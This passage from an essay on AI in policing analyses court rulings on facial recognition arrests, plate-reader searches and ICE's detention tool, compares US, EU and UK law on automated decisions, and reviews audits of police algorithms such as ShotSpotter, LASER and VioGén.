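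In the ICE case, officers had discretion to detain any particular person, so a system that checked decisions one at a time might have found nothing wrong. They had allegedly broken the law by no longer considering release for almost everybody, and only a check on the overall pattern would reveal that.

A narrower version seems more promising. The software could be built to block an arrest order unless the court's own register contained a warrant for that person. It wouldn't have to interpret the law, and the mayor would need to corrupt a court as well as the police. The protection would still depend on who could switch it off and on the court's integrity.

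A private supplier could also refuse, by forbidding some uses in its contract and withdrawing the software if a government broke the terms. To do so, it must be independent of the government and able to see what its product is doing. Xinjiang's supplier, CETC, belonged to the state and had not answered Human Rights Watch's questions by the time the 2019 report came out. The United States placed CETC under export controls in August 2018, citing national security, but Human Rights Watch found a January 2020 procurement document for a similar CETC platform in the city of Yinchuan, worth nearly $43 million. An outside company would have had difficulty spotting ICE's change, because removing one possible recommendation looks like routine maintenance. Terms of use are probably most effective when the supplier runs the system itself and the government has no ready replacement.

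### Records, and a judge ICE didn't follow

ICE's own records revealed the changes to its tool. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports that the New York Civil Liberties Union used a freedom of information request in 2018 to uncover what was happening at ICE's New York office. A federal judge, Alvin Hellerstein (2020), heard the lawsuit that followed, *Velesaca v. Decker*. Hausman analysed the data for the plaintiffs.

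| New York office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released, all cases | 16% | Under 2% |
| Given bond, all cases | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| Detained without bond, low-risk cases | 53% | 96% |

This fall is much larger than the halving in Hausman's later article. Not all of it can be attributed to the software, because the court figures compare periods of several years and so also reflect earlier changes and whatever the New York office was doing on its own.

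ICE's lawyers argued that the tool left decisions "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel", and a senior official swore that officers considered each person individually. He added that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with a conviction or pending charges. Hellerstein replied that this share couldn't explain the change, because ICE had not claimed that it rose sharply in 2017. He also said the agency could not credibly dispute its own data. He found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that a no-release policy existed, and barred the office from applying stricter standards than it had used before 6 June 2017.

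Stored records can therefore expose an abuse that no single file would reveal, but only if someone outside the agency can get them. Each file would have shown a human decision, and it took thousands of files to show that the decision was almost always the same.

Getting ICE to change was harder. Its officers had almost never overridden a recommendation to detain, but they were apparently much less responsive to a judge. In 2022 ICE agreed in a settlement to consider each person individually. City Limits reports that from March 2022 to February 2025, the office released 0.8% of people and set bond for 0.4%, no better than under the policy Hellerstein had tried to stop. In August 2025 he ordered ICE to comply and to work out a plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. Monitoring now lasts an extra day for every day that ICE fails to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders.

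Detainees could also ask an immigration judge to release them. The plaintiffs said that about 40% of those who got a proper bond hearing were granted bond, but that people waited weeks or months for a hearing. In Xinjiang the records emerged only through leaks, and there was no independent court where anyone could use them. Even a good court would be too slow for Brill if it only reviewed detentions afterwards, because the mayor needs the strike leaders in a cell for only one night. A judge who had to approve each arrest beforehand would at least have a chance to stop him.

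## What do existing laws allow?

Brill's standing order, which requires officers to detain everyone the software flags, would probably be unlawful today in the United States, the European Union and England. Ashby's rules, which require Officer Hale to look for other evidence before she arrests anyone, would probably be lawful in all three. Corran is the hard case because an officer there formally makes the decision, but she has only forty seconds to make it and strong reasons to follow the software.

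### The detective and the Magic 8 Ball

The most direct American ruling came on 6 November 2026, in Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against Ryan Kilmer, the Kentucky detective who had him jailed after a facial recognition search. Osorio sued under a federal statute that lets people claim damages from state officials who violate their constitutional rights. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and asked Judge Meredith to rule for him on the written pleadings. At that stage, a judge must assume the plaintiff's account is true.

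Diario Judicial reports another warning sign besides the poor match. The software had linked the bank's picture both to Osorio's police photograph and to a Facebook profile in the name of Yony Smith Npoles Charon. Kilmer decided that the profile belonged to Osorio, for reasons that don't appear in the file.

A warrant that looks valid normally protects an officer from a claim of false arrest. The officer loses that protection if he obtained the warrant with knowingly or recklessly misleading statements and the rest of the application does not establish probable cause. Most of Kilmer's criminal complaint described the crime, and only the "investigative tools" and the comparison of photographs connected Osorio to it. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Meredith saw "good reason" to believe Kilmer would not have got the warrant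 if he had explained how he reached his conclusion.

Meredith held that the Fourth Amendment forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. Kilmer had cited *Snyder v. United States*, in which an officer's failure to verify information did not make an arrest unlawful. Meredith replied that nobody had accused the officer in *Snyder* of misleading a court, and that failing to check information from an FBI file was materially different from doing nothing to corroborate AI.

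FBI files can be wrong too, so that distinction needs some defence. The difference is probably that a file records something an investigator believed about a particular person, while a facial recognition search only ranks people by how much they look like a picture.

Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right. He argued that Osorio had cited no case holding that relying only on facial recognition is unconstitutional. Under that argument, the first officers to misuse any new technology would usually escape liability, because no court would have ruled on it yet. Meredith found the right clearly established in older cases, one about unreliable evidence and another about recklessly false statements. He added that the violation, as alleged, was obvious enough to need no precedent.

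To show why, he imagined a detective investigating a bank robbery with a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions. The detective asks it whether each passer-by is the robber. The answer is no for the first person and yes for the second, so the detective applies for a warrant to arrest the second, citing "investigative tools". Meredith accepted that facial recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but thought that trusting either without question was much the same.

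The comparison understates the software's accuracy. In the British laboratory test, it nearly always ranked the right person first when that person was in the database. But Kilmer had no way of knowing whether the man at the bank was in the database, and he allegedly did nothing to find out whether Osorio had been in Kentucky. His department's policy also warned him not to rely on the match alone. Such warnings are common in the state. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers police a template policy under which facial recognition "does not by itself establish probable cause".

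The case is at an early stage. Meredith accepted an amended complaint from Osorio, gave Kilmer 14 days to answer it, and called both sides to a hearing on 19 November to discuss the timetable. Kilmer could still get immunity if evidence shows that Kilmer did more than Osorio alleges. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and its reasoning depends on the combined allegations that Kilmer neither corroborated the match nor told the court about it. A detective who disclosed an uncorroborated match and still got a warrant would have a better defence.

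Robert Dillon's lawsuit in Florida also concerns facts that police left out of a warrant application. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), his lawyers argue that no reasonable magistrate would have found probable cause had the application included them. The omitted facts include the poor quality of the picture and the differences between Dillon's features and the suspect's. No court has yet ruled on this argument.

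### Dogs, old warrants and misread plates

American courts were deciding when police could rely on fallible sources long before facial recognition. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a police dog alerted at the door handle of a truck. The officer searched the truck and found ingredients for making methamphetamine, none of which the dog was trained to detect. Florida's highest court required records of how often the dog had been wrong in the field, but the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. It held that if a genuine organisation has certified a dog after testing it in controlled conditions, a judge may presume that the dog's alert gives probable cause for a search, unless the defendant produces evidence to the contrary.

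A software supplier could argue that a certified algorithm deserves the same treatment as a certified drug dog. This is the best argument in American law for letting an output justify an enforcement action by itself, but it works better for some outputs than others. A dog is tested on whether it can tell if a place contains drugs, which is what the officer wants to know. A laboratory test of facial recognition measures how well the software can tell whether two pictures show the same person, but the officer needs to know how likely it is that a candidate from a database of millions robbed the bank. That also depends on whether the robber is in the database. *Harris* also concerned the search of a truck, which harms an innocent driver far less than a week in jail would.

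In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that prosecutors could use evidence from an arrest based on a database error. A clerk in Alabama had told an officer that a neighbouring county had a warrant out for Bennie Herring. The officer arrested him and found drugs and a pistol. The county had withdrawn the warrant five months earlier, but nobody had updated the computer. The Court held that one careless mistake by someone other than the arresting officer did not justify throwing out the evidence.

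In *Herring*, the Court assumed that the arrest violated the Fourth Amendment and considered only whether the evidence could be used. Defendants often have no practical remedy other than excluding the evidence, so the ruling weakens the incentive to keep records accurate. The Court left room for exclusion where police maintain a system recklessly or its errors are routine. An algorithm that makes the same mistake in every police force seems closer to a routine error than to one clerk's lapse, though *Herring* doesn't settle the point.

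The closest case to police acting on a live alert is *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014). A camera on a police car misread one digit of Denise Green's number plate and matched her Lexus to a stolen truck. The officers radioed the alert to a sergeant, who stopped her without reading the plate himself. Police pointed guns at her, made her kneel and handcuffed her. A federal appeal court let her sue. It assumed that an unconfirmed alert is not, by itself, reasonable suspicion. The dispute was over whether the sergeant could trust that his colleagues had checked it.

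He could have avoided the mistake by looking at the plate or noticing that the vehicle was a Lexus rather than a truck. The human contribution to a traffic stop can therefore be very small. *Kansas v. Glover* (2020) supports this conclusion. A deputy ran a plate, learned that the owner had lost his driving licence, and stopped the vehicle without checking who was driving. The Supreme Court held that he could reasonably assume it was the owner unless something suggested otherwise. By that reasoning, the Woodburn officers' failure to check who was driving the van would not in itself have made the stop unlawful if they had a lawful reason to stop its owner.

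### A month of somebody's journeys

Obtaining an output can also be unlawful even if the output is accurate. Tulsa County deputy Freddie Alaniz was watching a motorway when he noticed a rented Mazda with California plates. Before seeing the driver do anything particularly suspicious, he searched two plate-reader databases and got more than 50 records of the car's locations over about 30 days, according to Police1's *When a license plate search becomes a tracking search*. He then stopped the driver, a woman named Kyle, for following another car too closely.

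Alaniz gave Kyle a warning and asked to search the car. When she refused, he detained her until a drug dog could arrive. KGOU's *Oklahoma federal judge rules deputy's unwarranted Flock camera searches violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged her with possessing 91 pounds of methamphetamine. Judge Sara Hill excluded all evidence obtained after the database search.

Hill accepted that an officer may look at a passing number plate, but she considered reconstructing a month of someone's movements a search, for which Alaniz should have got a warrant. She relied on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court protected 127 days of a phone's location records. She also held that Kyle's rental car, nervousness, smoking and unusual travel plans didn't distinguish Kyle enough from innocent travellers to justify detaining her after the warning.

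Two of these are close to the signs that the Border Patrol's software looks for, such as rental cars and short trips. If they are too weak when a deputy notices them, it's hard to see why they would be stronger when an algorithm does. Hill's reasoning about the search also causes a problem for automatic alerts, because a program that checks every passing car's movements over the past month would repeat Alaniz's search for each driver, without grounds to suspect most of them.

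But other courts may well disagree with Hill. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), published before her decision, found that federal courts had generally rejected challenges to plate readers. Some judges had warned that linking more cameras, or adding AI, might eventually change the outcome. Hill's decision came from a trial court, and no higher court has specifically held that searching a plate-reader database is a Fourth Amendment search.

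### Which evidence counts as corroboration?

Osorio's suit survived because Kilmer allegedly relied on the match alone. Porcha Woodruff's suit failed because Detroit police also had an identification by the victim of a carjacking, who had wrongly picked her photograph from a line-up that police built around a facial recognition result. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons". But she dismissed the claim in August 2025 because Woodruff's lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause, White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*. The officer had not been immediately aware of evidence ruling Woodruff out as an accomplice. Her lawyer said he would appeal.

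In a brief supporting Woodruff, the ACLU (2024) had argued that a witness identification based solely on such a search is inherently suggestive. As in Dillon's case, the witness's choice added little to the match. If courts treat such an identification as corroboration, the rule against relying only on AI is easy to satisfy.

White reports that Detroit had tightened its rules before Levy ruled, because of the arrests of Woodruff and Robert Williams. Police had arrested Williams for shoplifting after a false match. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), his lawyers quote the city's former police chief, James Craig, as saying that the technology on its own would misidentify people about 96% of the time. The city paid Williams $300,000 in a 2024 settlement, which also barred arrests based only on a match, or on a match and a line-up built from it. The settlement binds only Detroit,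 but it is stricter than Levy's ruling because it bars arrests based on the combination of evidence that defeated Woodruff's claim.

An Ohio judge had been more demanding than Levy. Cleveland police had footage of a murder, but it was too poor to identify the killer. Six days after the murder, cameras elsewhere in the city recorded a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothes and walk. Clearview's facial recognition software returned eight photographs as possible matches for that man, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert. Police got a warrant to search Tolbert's home and found a gun. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that Judge Richard McMonagle threw out the evidence. He compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which can't establish probable cause alone.

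Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence in that case, because it would have shown only that a man walked like the killer. The warrant application did not mention the software or the other people it had suggested. Prosecutors replied that police had not relied only on AI, and appealed. The ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025) still listed the appeal as active in December 2025.

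Some officers have apparently arrested people on a facial recognition match alone. In September 2023, security staff at a casino in Reno, Nevada, stopped Jason Killinger because software had matched him to a man they had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger carried several documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. The officer, Richard Jager, phoned his sergeant, who told him to make the arrest so that fingerprints could establish the man's identity. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the complaint quotes Jager's later testimony that such an arrest required corroboration and that he had none. He did try to corroborate the match, but he used the arrest to get evidence he should have had before making it. The suit also alleges thousands of similar arrests, which no court has confirmed.

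Several states limit by law how police can use facial recognition matches. In Washington, police may not use a match as the sole basis for probable cause. Maryland requires additional, independently obtained evidence, which seems to exclude a line-up built on the match. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill limiting the use of matches in arrest warrants. These laws cover only facial recognition, so they wouldn't protect someone whom officers stopped because of a risk score or a travel pattern.

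### What the judge gets to see

A judge can enforce any of these rules only if someone discloses that police used an AI system. Virginia's 2022 facial recognition law bars police from using a match to establish probable cause in a warrant affidavit, although a defendant may use one to show innocence. Detectives must therefore find other evidence, but the judge might not learn why police showed a witness the suspect's photograph.

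In June 2026, New Jersey's Supreme Court held in *State v. Miles* that prosecutors must disclose any use of facial recognition in an investigation and explain how police used it. The court called this "necessary to safeguard a defendant's right to a fair trial" (Lesley, 2026, *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*). But defendants receive this information only after they have been arrested, and Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail without ever reaching a trial.

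In the Arizona drink-driving case, a note on the trooper's probable cause statement disclosed the use of an AI tool, Truleo, and said that every fact came from the trooper's own account. ABC15 reports that the commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, objected that this account was missing and wrote that the court was "unable to determine probable cause at this time".

Fenzel asked for information about what the software had contributed, but he did not hold that AI-assisted reports can never justify detention. Prosecutors later charged the suspect, Anthony Quidera, anyway. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) reports that Quidera then missed a court date on 12 November. The trooper had reported that Quidera's breath smelled of alcohol and that he showed all six signs in an eye test. If the trooper observed these things, there was plenty of evidence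 to hold Quidera.

The Arizona trooper disclosed the software and failed to satisfy the court, while Kilmer left it out and got his warrant. Officers may conclude that it is safer to say nothing unless they face a penalty for concealment, as Kilmer now might. A California law that took effect in 2026 requires police to disclose AI use in their reports and keep the first AI-generated draft. A judge could then compare the draft with the signed version, although the draft doesn't show what the officer actually saw.

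### Europe's bans and their exceptions

European law prohibits relying on a machine alone more explicitly than American law does. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned police from using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. For example, they could not visit a man merely because software gave him a high score based on his age, address and relatives. The ban doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime. It generally doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen either.

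Article 5 also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a judge or independent authority must normally authorise each use beforehand. In an urgent case, police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours.

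Even when an alert is authorised, Article 5(3) prohibits anyone from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. An arrest surely has such an effect, but it is less clear whether asking someone for their name does.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act is the most specific rule about human checks. Two trained people must separately verify a match from remote biometric identification, including live and retrospective facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. But this requirement doesn't apply to policing or border control where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so a government could drop the second check for decisions that lead to arrest. Even where the check remains, a second officer who only compares the same two faces could easily repeat the first one's mistake.

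Article 26(10) covers retrospective searches for a suspect. Police must get authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation when they are first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. A search like Kilmer's, using a picture of the man at the bank counter, would probably fall under this exception, but the article would still forbid an arrest based only on the result.

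The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 14(5) and 26(10), until 2 December 2027. Until then, the main protection against wrongful arrest after a retrospective search is Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, an older data protection law for police. It requires member states to ban decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. Legislators can make exceptions if they provide safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention.

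An EU member state could pass a law allowing a machine to direct some enforcement actions, such as stopping every car that a plate reader flags as stolen. It could not pass such a law for arrests based on a live face match, because Article 5 of the AI Act makes no exception for national laws.

### Could the alert itself be the decision?

Under all these European rules, a police force can say that its decisions were not "solely" automated if an officer approves each alert, even in two seconds. The SCHUFA judgment might close this loophole, because it treats a credit score as the decision when the lender relies heavily on the score, even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

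In Corran, this would mean the alert itself counted as the decision, because officers nearly always detain the person it identifies. The town could no longer rely on its written orders, which tell officers to decide for themselves. It would need a law that authorised automated decisions and provided safeguards. Even such a law would not be enough for live face matches.

There are two reasons to doubt that courts will go this far. In SCHUFA, the Court interpreted Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers ordinary data use, rather than the Directive for police. The two provisions have similar wording but belong to separate laws with different exceptions. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. The credit agency calculated the score and the bank refused the loan, so if only the refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not have obtained an explanation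 from the company that knew how the score worked. That gap may not exist where a police force runs its own software, although it could reappear when a supplier or a central agency sends alerts to local officers.

An alert also differs from a credit score because it may at first lead only to a conversation. In London, officers spoke to six people after false alerts and arrested none. A court might find that the officers' decisions, rather than the alerts, determined what happened to those people. In Corran, it could find that the alerts determined the outcome. Someone would have to prove how officers normally behave, which would be hard for a person complaining of a single wrongful arrest.

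The Court of Justice has been more specific about airline passenger records. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), it considered a system that compares travellers' bookings with police databases and risk criteria. The Court required an official to review each match individually by non-automated means, and required states to give these officials clear criteria. It cited figures for 2018 and 2019 showing that review found at least five in six of the people the system identified to be false matches. In southern Xinjiang, by contrast, officials cleared fewer than 2% of the people their platform flagged.

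### Whose suspicion is it?

The United Kingdom has loosened its restrictions on automated decisions by police. Its previous data protection law barred police from taking a significant decision solely by automated means unless another law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps a similar restriction only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as biometrics or health records. For other decisions, police may rely on automation alone if they tell the person affected and let them challenge the result and obtain human intervention.

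Police can skip these safeguards when necessary to avoid, for example, prejudicing an investigation. A human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, but by then an arrested person might already be in a cell.

The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was based on profiling. Ministers can define meaningful involvement further in regulations. Under the Act's definition, pressing a button isn't automatically enough, but it is unclear whether Corran's forty seconds would be.

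A constable in England and Wales who makes an arrest without a warrant must have reasonable grounds to suspect the person and to believe that the arrest is necessary. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996), the House of Lords held that an arrest was lawful because a briefing from superiors had given the arresting officer grounds for suspicion. But the officer had to hold that suspicion himself, and a bare order to arrest someone would not have been enough.

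If a superior's order isn't enough, an instruction on a phone probably isn't either. When Hale gets only a photograph and an instruction to detain, as she did with the woman in Brill, she has no suspicion of her own. This seems to be a serious obstacle for any system that directs arrests without explaining them, but less of one for a system that gives reasons. In *Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire* (2001), the Court of Appeal accepted that an entry on the Police National Computer will usually give an officer reasonable grounds for suspicion, even if it later proves wrong. An alert that states the offence and the source of the information might do the same.

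Hale would still have to consider whether the arrest was necessary, but Brill's order would stop her from doing so. The man on bail who is changing buses on his way to a hospital may have broken his conditions, but she might reasonably think that taking his name and reporting the breach would be enough.

Under public law, officials who have discretion may follow a policy, but they must not fetter their discretion by refusing to consider exceptions. They also can't hand the decision to someone else without authority. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a minister refused permission to quarry farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court held that he had in effect let his colleague decide. He had formally made the decision, as an officer in Corran formally makes an arrest, so the case offers a way to challenge arrests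 that an AI system directs in practice. As with SCHUFA, the challenger would need evidence of how decisions were really made.

In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also failed to investigate properly whether the software was biased. The case was mostly about what happens before the software alerts officers to a match. When the force pointed out that officers checked each match, the court replied that humans can make mistakes too, particularly when identifying people.

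England and Wales had no statute dedicated to police facial recognition when the government opened a consultation on new rules in December 2025. Forces relied on common-law powers and on data protection, human rights and equality law. Detailed instructions on thresholds, watchlists and checking alerts came from guidance and forces' own policies, which are easier to change than an Act of Parliament.

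In their 2026 facial recognition trial, Western Australia Police had a rule that an alert alone was not grounds for arrest. The state's general law supports this rule, because an officer arresting on reasonable suspicion must personally have grounds for suspecting the person, and those grounds must be objectively reasonable. The rule doesn't specify how much more than an alert an officer needs. If the watchlist entry is based on a valid warrant, the officer may only need to confirm the person's name, but that confirmation proves very little if the entry is based on an old photograph and a detective's theory.

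### How much must the human do?

| Jurisdiction and action | Is the machine's output enough? | What must a human add? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, traffic stop | Not an unconfirmed plate alert | Possibly only a check of the plate, if the record gives a lawful reason to stop the car |
| United States, arrest | No, under *Osorio*, though other courts need not follow it | Corroboration, but courts disagree about what counts |
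| EU, arrest after a live face match | No | Some other basis for the decision; two-person checks from December 2027, with exceptions |
| EU, other automated police decisions | Only if a law allows it | A right to human intervention |
| England and Wales, arrest without a warrant | No, if it is a bare instruction; perhaps, if it gives reasons | The officer's own suspicion and a judgement that the arrest is necessary |
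| Western Australia, arrest after a face match | No | Reasonable grounds that the officer personally holds |

All of these jurisdictions restrict arrests based only on a machine's output, but none defines how much human involvement is enough. Suppose Hale looks at an alert for ten seconds, thinks the faces are similar, and presses "confirm". In the United States, her opinion might count as independent judgement or as a repetition of the match. In Europe, her review counts as human involvement unless a court extends SCHUFA to policing. In England, she must sincerely suspect the man and her suspicion must be reasonable. She may meet the first requirement, but it is unclear whether an alert is enough to meet the second.

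European data protection authorities have tried to fill the gap with guidance on automated decisions. They say the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data. This would rule out a clerk who can only press "confirm", but it might not rule out an officer in Corran who has the authority to let a man go and is afraid to use it because of what happened to the last officer who did.

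Detroit's settlement is narrower but easier to apply, because it specifies what evidence isn't enough for an arrest. A judge can see from the file whether a detective had anything beyond a match and a line-up. To find out whether an officer's review was meaningful, the judge would need to know how long it took, what information the officer had, and how often officers in that force reject an alert.

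## How should such a system be audited?

The police could automatically record how long officers in Corran spend on each alert and how often they reject one. Someone outside the force would then need to compare these records with what happened to the people involved, and would need the power to act on the result. Auditors in several countries have tried to do this with police software, but the records they needed were often missing or withheld.

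### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

In 2018 Chicago agreed to pay $33 million over three years for ShotSpotter, a network of microphones. An algorithm flags sounds that resemble gunfire, and a ShotSpotter employee listens to the recording. If the employee thinks it was a gun, the city sends officers to the location. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the city's Office of Inspector General, traced every alert that sent officers out between January 2020 and May 2021.

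| What the records show | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Officers sent | 50,176 | 100% |
| Outcome recorded | 41,830 | 83% |
| Evidence of a gun crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Linked to a documented stop | 1,056 | 2.1% |
| Linked stop led to an arrest | 244 | 0.5% |
| Linked stop turned up a gun | 152 | 0.3% |

Some of the alerts outside the 9.1% were probably correct, since someone who fires a gun from a car may leave no evidence behind, so the figure doesn't measure how often the system is right. The auditors also couldn't link a stop to an alert unless the officer had written down the right event number, and another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but had no matching number. The inspector general's office concluded that if missing or unmatched records explained the low figures, the department's record-keeping was obstructing any meaningful analysis.

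The auditors then read 72 of the unmatched reports. In ten, officers had cited how often alerts occurred in the area to justify a stop or a pat-down. In one of the ten, a man had raised his middle finger at a patrol car. The officers saw something heavy in his pocket and gave the "many Shot Spotter alerts" nearby as one reason to think it was a gun. They found no weapon. The officers were not responding to an alert, so an audit that only traced what happened after each alert would have missed this case.

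The inspector general's office made no recommendations. The city had already extended the contract by two years, eight months before the findings came out.

### A list without dates in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles scheme that gave people points for arrests, gang membership and police contacts was part of a programme called Operation LASER. The inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the city's police, examined it in *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019).

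Each police area was supposed to list the 12 people with the most points. The auditors visited eight areas and found that five took informal suggestions from officers and two didn't use the points at all. The database held 637 people, 112 of whom had a score of zero. Only 255 had a detailed score, and 44% of those had at most one arrest for a violent crime. Staff made someone active or inactive by ticking a box that recorded no date, so the auditors couldn't tell how long anyone had been on the list. About a third of the updates described arrests, but in most cases nobody could tell whether the programme had led to them.

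A test of the scoring formula would have found almost none of this, because many officers weren't following the formula. The auditors also found that the racial makeup of the list was roughly similar to that of people arrested for violent crime. This is weak reassurance, because if officers arrest one group too readily, the list and the arrest figures will share that bias.

This audit did lead to change. The department suspended the list of people in August 2018, during the review. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019) reports that the chief ended the whole programme the day after commissioners questioned it at a public meeting in April 2019. His spokesman told reporters that the data were "inconsistent", according to Government Technology.

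### Auditors who had to stay outside

Spain's VioGén system, launched in 2007, estimates how much danger a woman is in after she reports abuse by a partner or former partner. From 2018 onwards, Eticas, a company that audits algorithms, offered the government a free and confidential internal audit. According to Eticas (2024), the government welcomed the offer but never accepted it. In 2021, Eticas and a foundation that supports survivors of domestic violence began an audit without official access. They interviewed women and used public information, including court data on women who had been killed.

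Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that police kept the automatic score in 95% of cases, and that 35% of women knew their score. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* adds that between 2003 and 2021, partners or former partners murdered 71 women who had previously reported abuse to the police. Those on the system had risk scores of "negligible" or "medium".

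These deaths are a strong reason to examine VioGén, but they don't give its error rate. To calculate that, Eticas would have needed the ministry's records of how many women received each score and what happened to all of them.

British academics also worked from outside. Radiya-Dixit and Neff (2023) compiled a list of legal and ethical standards and applied it to three police uses of facial recognition, all of which failed. The three were live trials by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, and a South Wales trial on officers' phones (Radiya-Dixit, 2022, *A Sociotechnical Audit*). Computing's *Police use of facial recognition not ethical or legal* reports that the forces had published so little demographic data on arrests and other outcomes that it was hard to tell whether the tools perpetuated racial profiling. This kind of audit can't replace a test of errors, because a force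 can fail it with accurate software or pass it with poor software.

### Official inspections, and systems that nobody inspected

National auditors can demand access that Eticas didn't have. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) checked each algorithm against a set of basic requirements, and six fell short. One was the police's Criminality Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when crime is likely. The police weren't checking it for bias. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. In Brill, where a single official could add a rule about phone calls to a union, not knowing who had access would matter more than a slightly inaccurate face match.

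For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 Dutch government organisations what AI they used. They listed 433 systems but had published only 5% of them in the national register. The police had 23, more than any other organisation. The organisations said they had not weighed the risks against the benefits for more than half the systems, and the auditors saw an incentive for them to classify their own systems as low risk.

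More recently, Dutch inspectors examined Oxrec, an algorithm used in probation. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that the most serious error they found was that it underestimated the risk of reoffending. Separately, researchers had warned the justice ministry in 2020 that using postcodes could indirectly lead to ethnic profiling. An official said she couldn't rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences because of the system, though she thought it very unlikely.

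Two risk models in the Bristol area ran for years before the police dropped them as "inaccurate" and "not fit for operational use", Cardoso reports. Avon and Somerset Police said they had an ethics group to review such systems. In 2023 the force disclosed that the group had never met, explaining that no model had raised potential ethical issues, although the group was supposed to look for those issues. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, write that forces rarely evaluate such tools for racial disparities or share the results. By 2025, police forces had contributed only two entries to the UK's public record of government algorithms.

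A force shouldn't decide for itself whether its system is risky enough to audit. A simple rule would be to audit any system whose output can lead to a stop, search, raid or arrest.

### Before any officer gets an alert

If Ashby wants to install the camera system at its bus station, the auditors should first ask what the system is for, which law permits that use, and where its data came from.

Alvi Choudhury's case shows why the last question matters. Gould's *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* describes how police arrested him for a burglary in Milton Keynes after a facial recognition search and held him for almost ten hours, although he lived more than 100 miles away in Southampton. His photograph was in the police database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. Gould is the solicitor suing the police for him, so this is one side's account. Auditors could easily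 check how many pictures on Ashby's watchlist come from arrests that did not lead to a conviction.

Some proposals should fail at this first stage. Jorgensen and colleagues asked 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to rate 13 uses of AI in policing. All four groups that returned a verdict on scoring individuals' risk of offending called it unacceptable, objecting to the idea itself rather than to how well it might work. All three groups that rated live facial recognition would allow it in specific contexts with rigorous checks. The organisers mostly recruited people already working on racial bias, so the votes don't represent the public. Still, a town that holds such a meeting before it signs a contract can drop a bad idea at little cost.

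The auditors should next test accuracy where officers will use the system, because the software in Essex did much worse in the street than in the laboratory. In Ashby, volunteers could pass the camera at rush hour, in the rain and with their hoods up. Only the auditors would know which volunteers were on a test watchlist. For a system that searches records, the auditors could add invented files with known answers. If two files differ only in postcode and one gets a much higher score, the postcode is affecting the score.

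Ashby should then run a silent trial, in which the system works normally and stores its alerts but doesn't send them to officers. The auditors would see how many alerts to expect and which people officers would have stopped, without anyone being wrongly detained. A silent trial is especially useful for testing predictions, because scores that officers never see can't affect whom they arrest. The auditors can therefore compare the scores with later events without causing a feedback loop.

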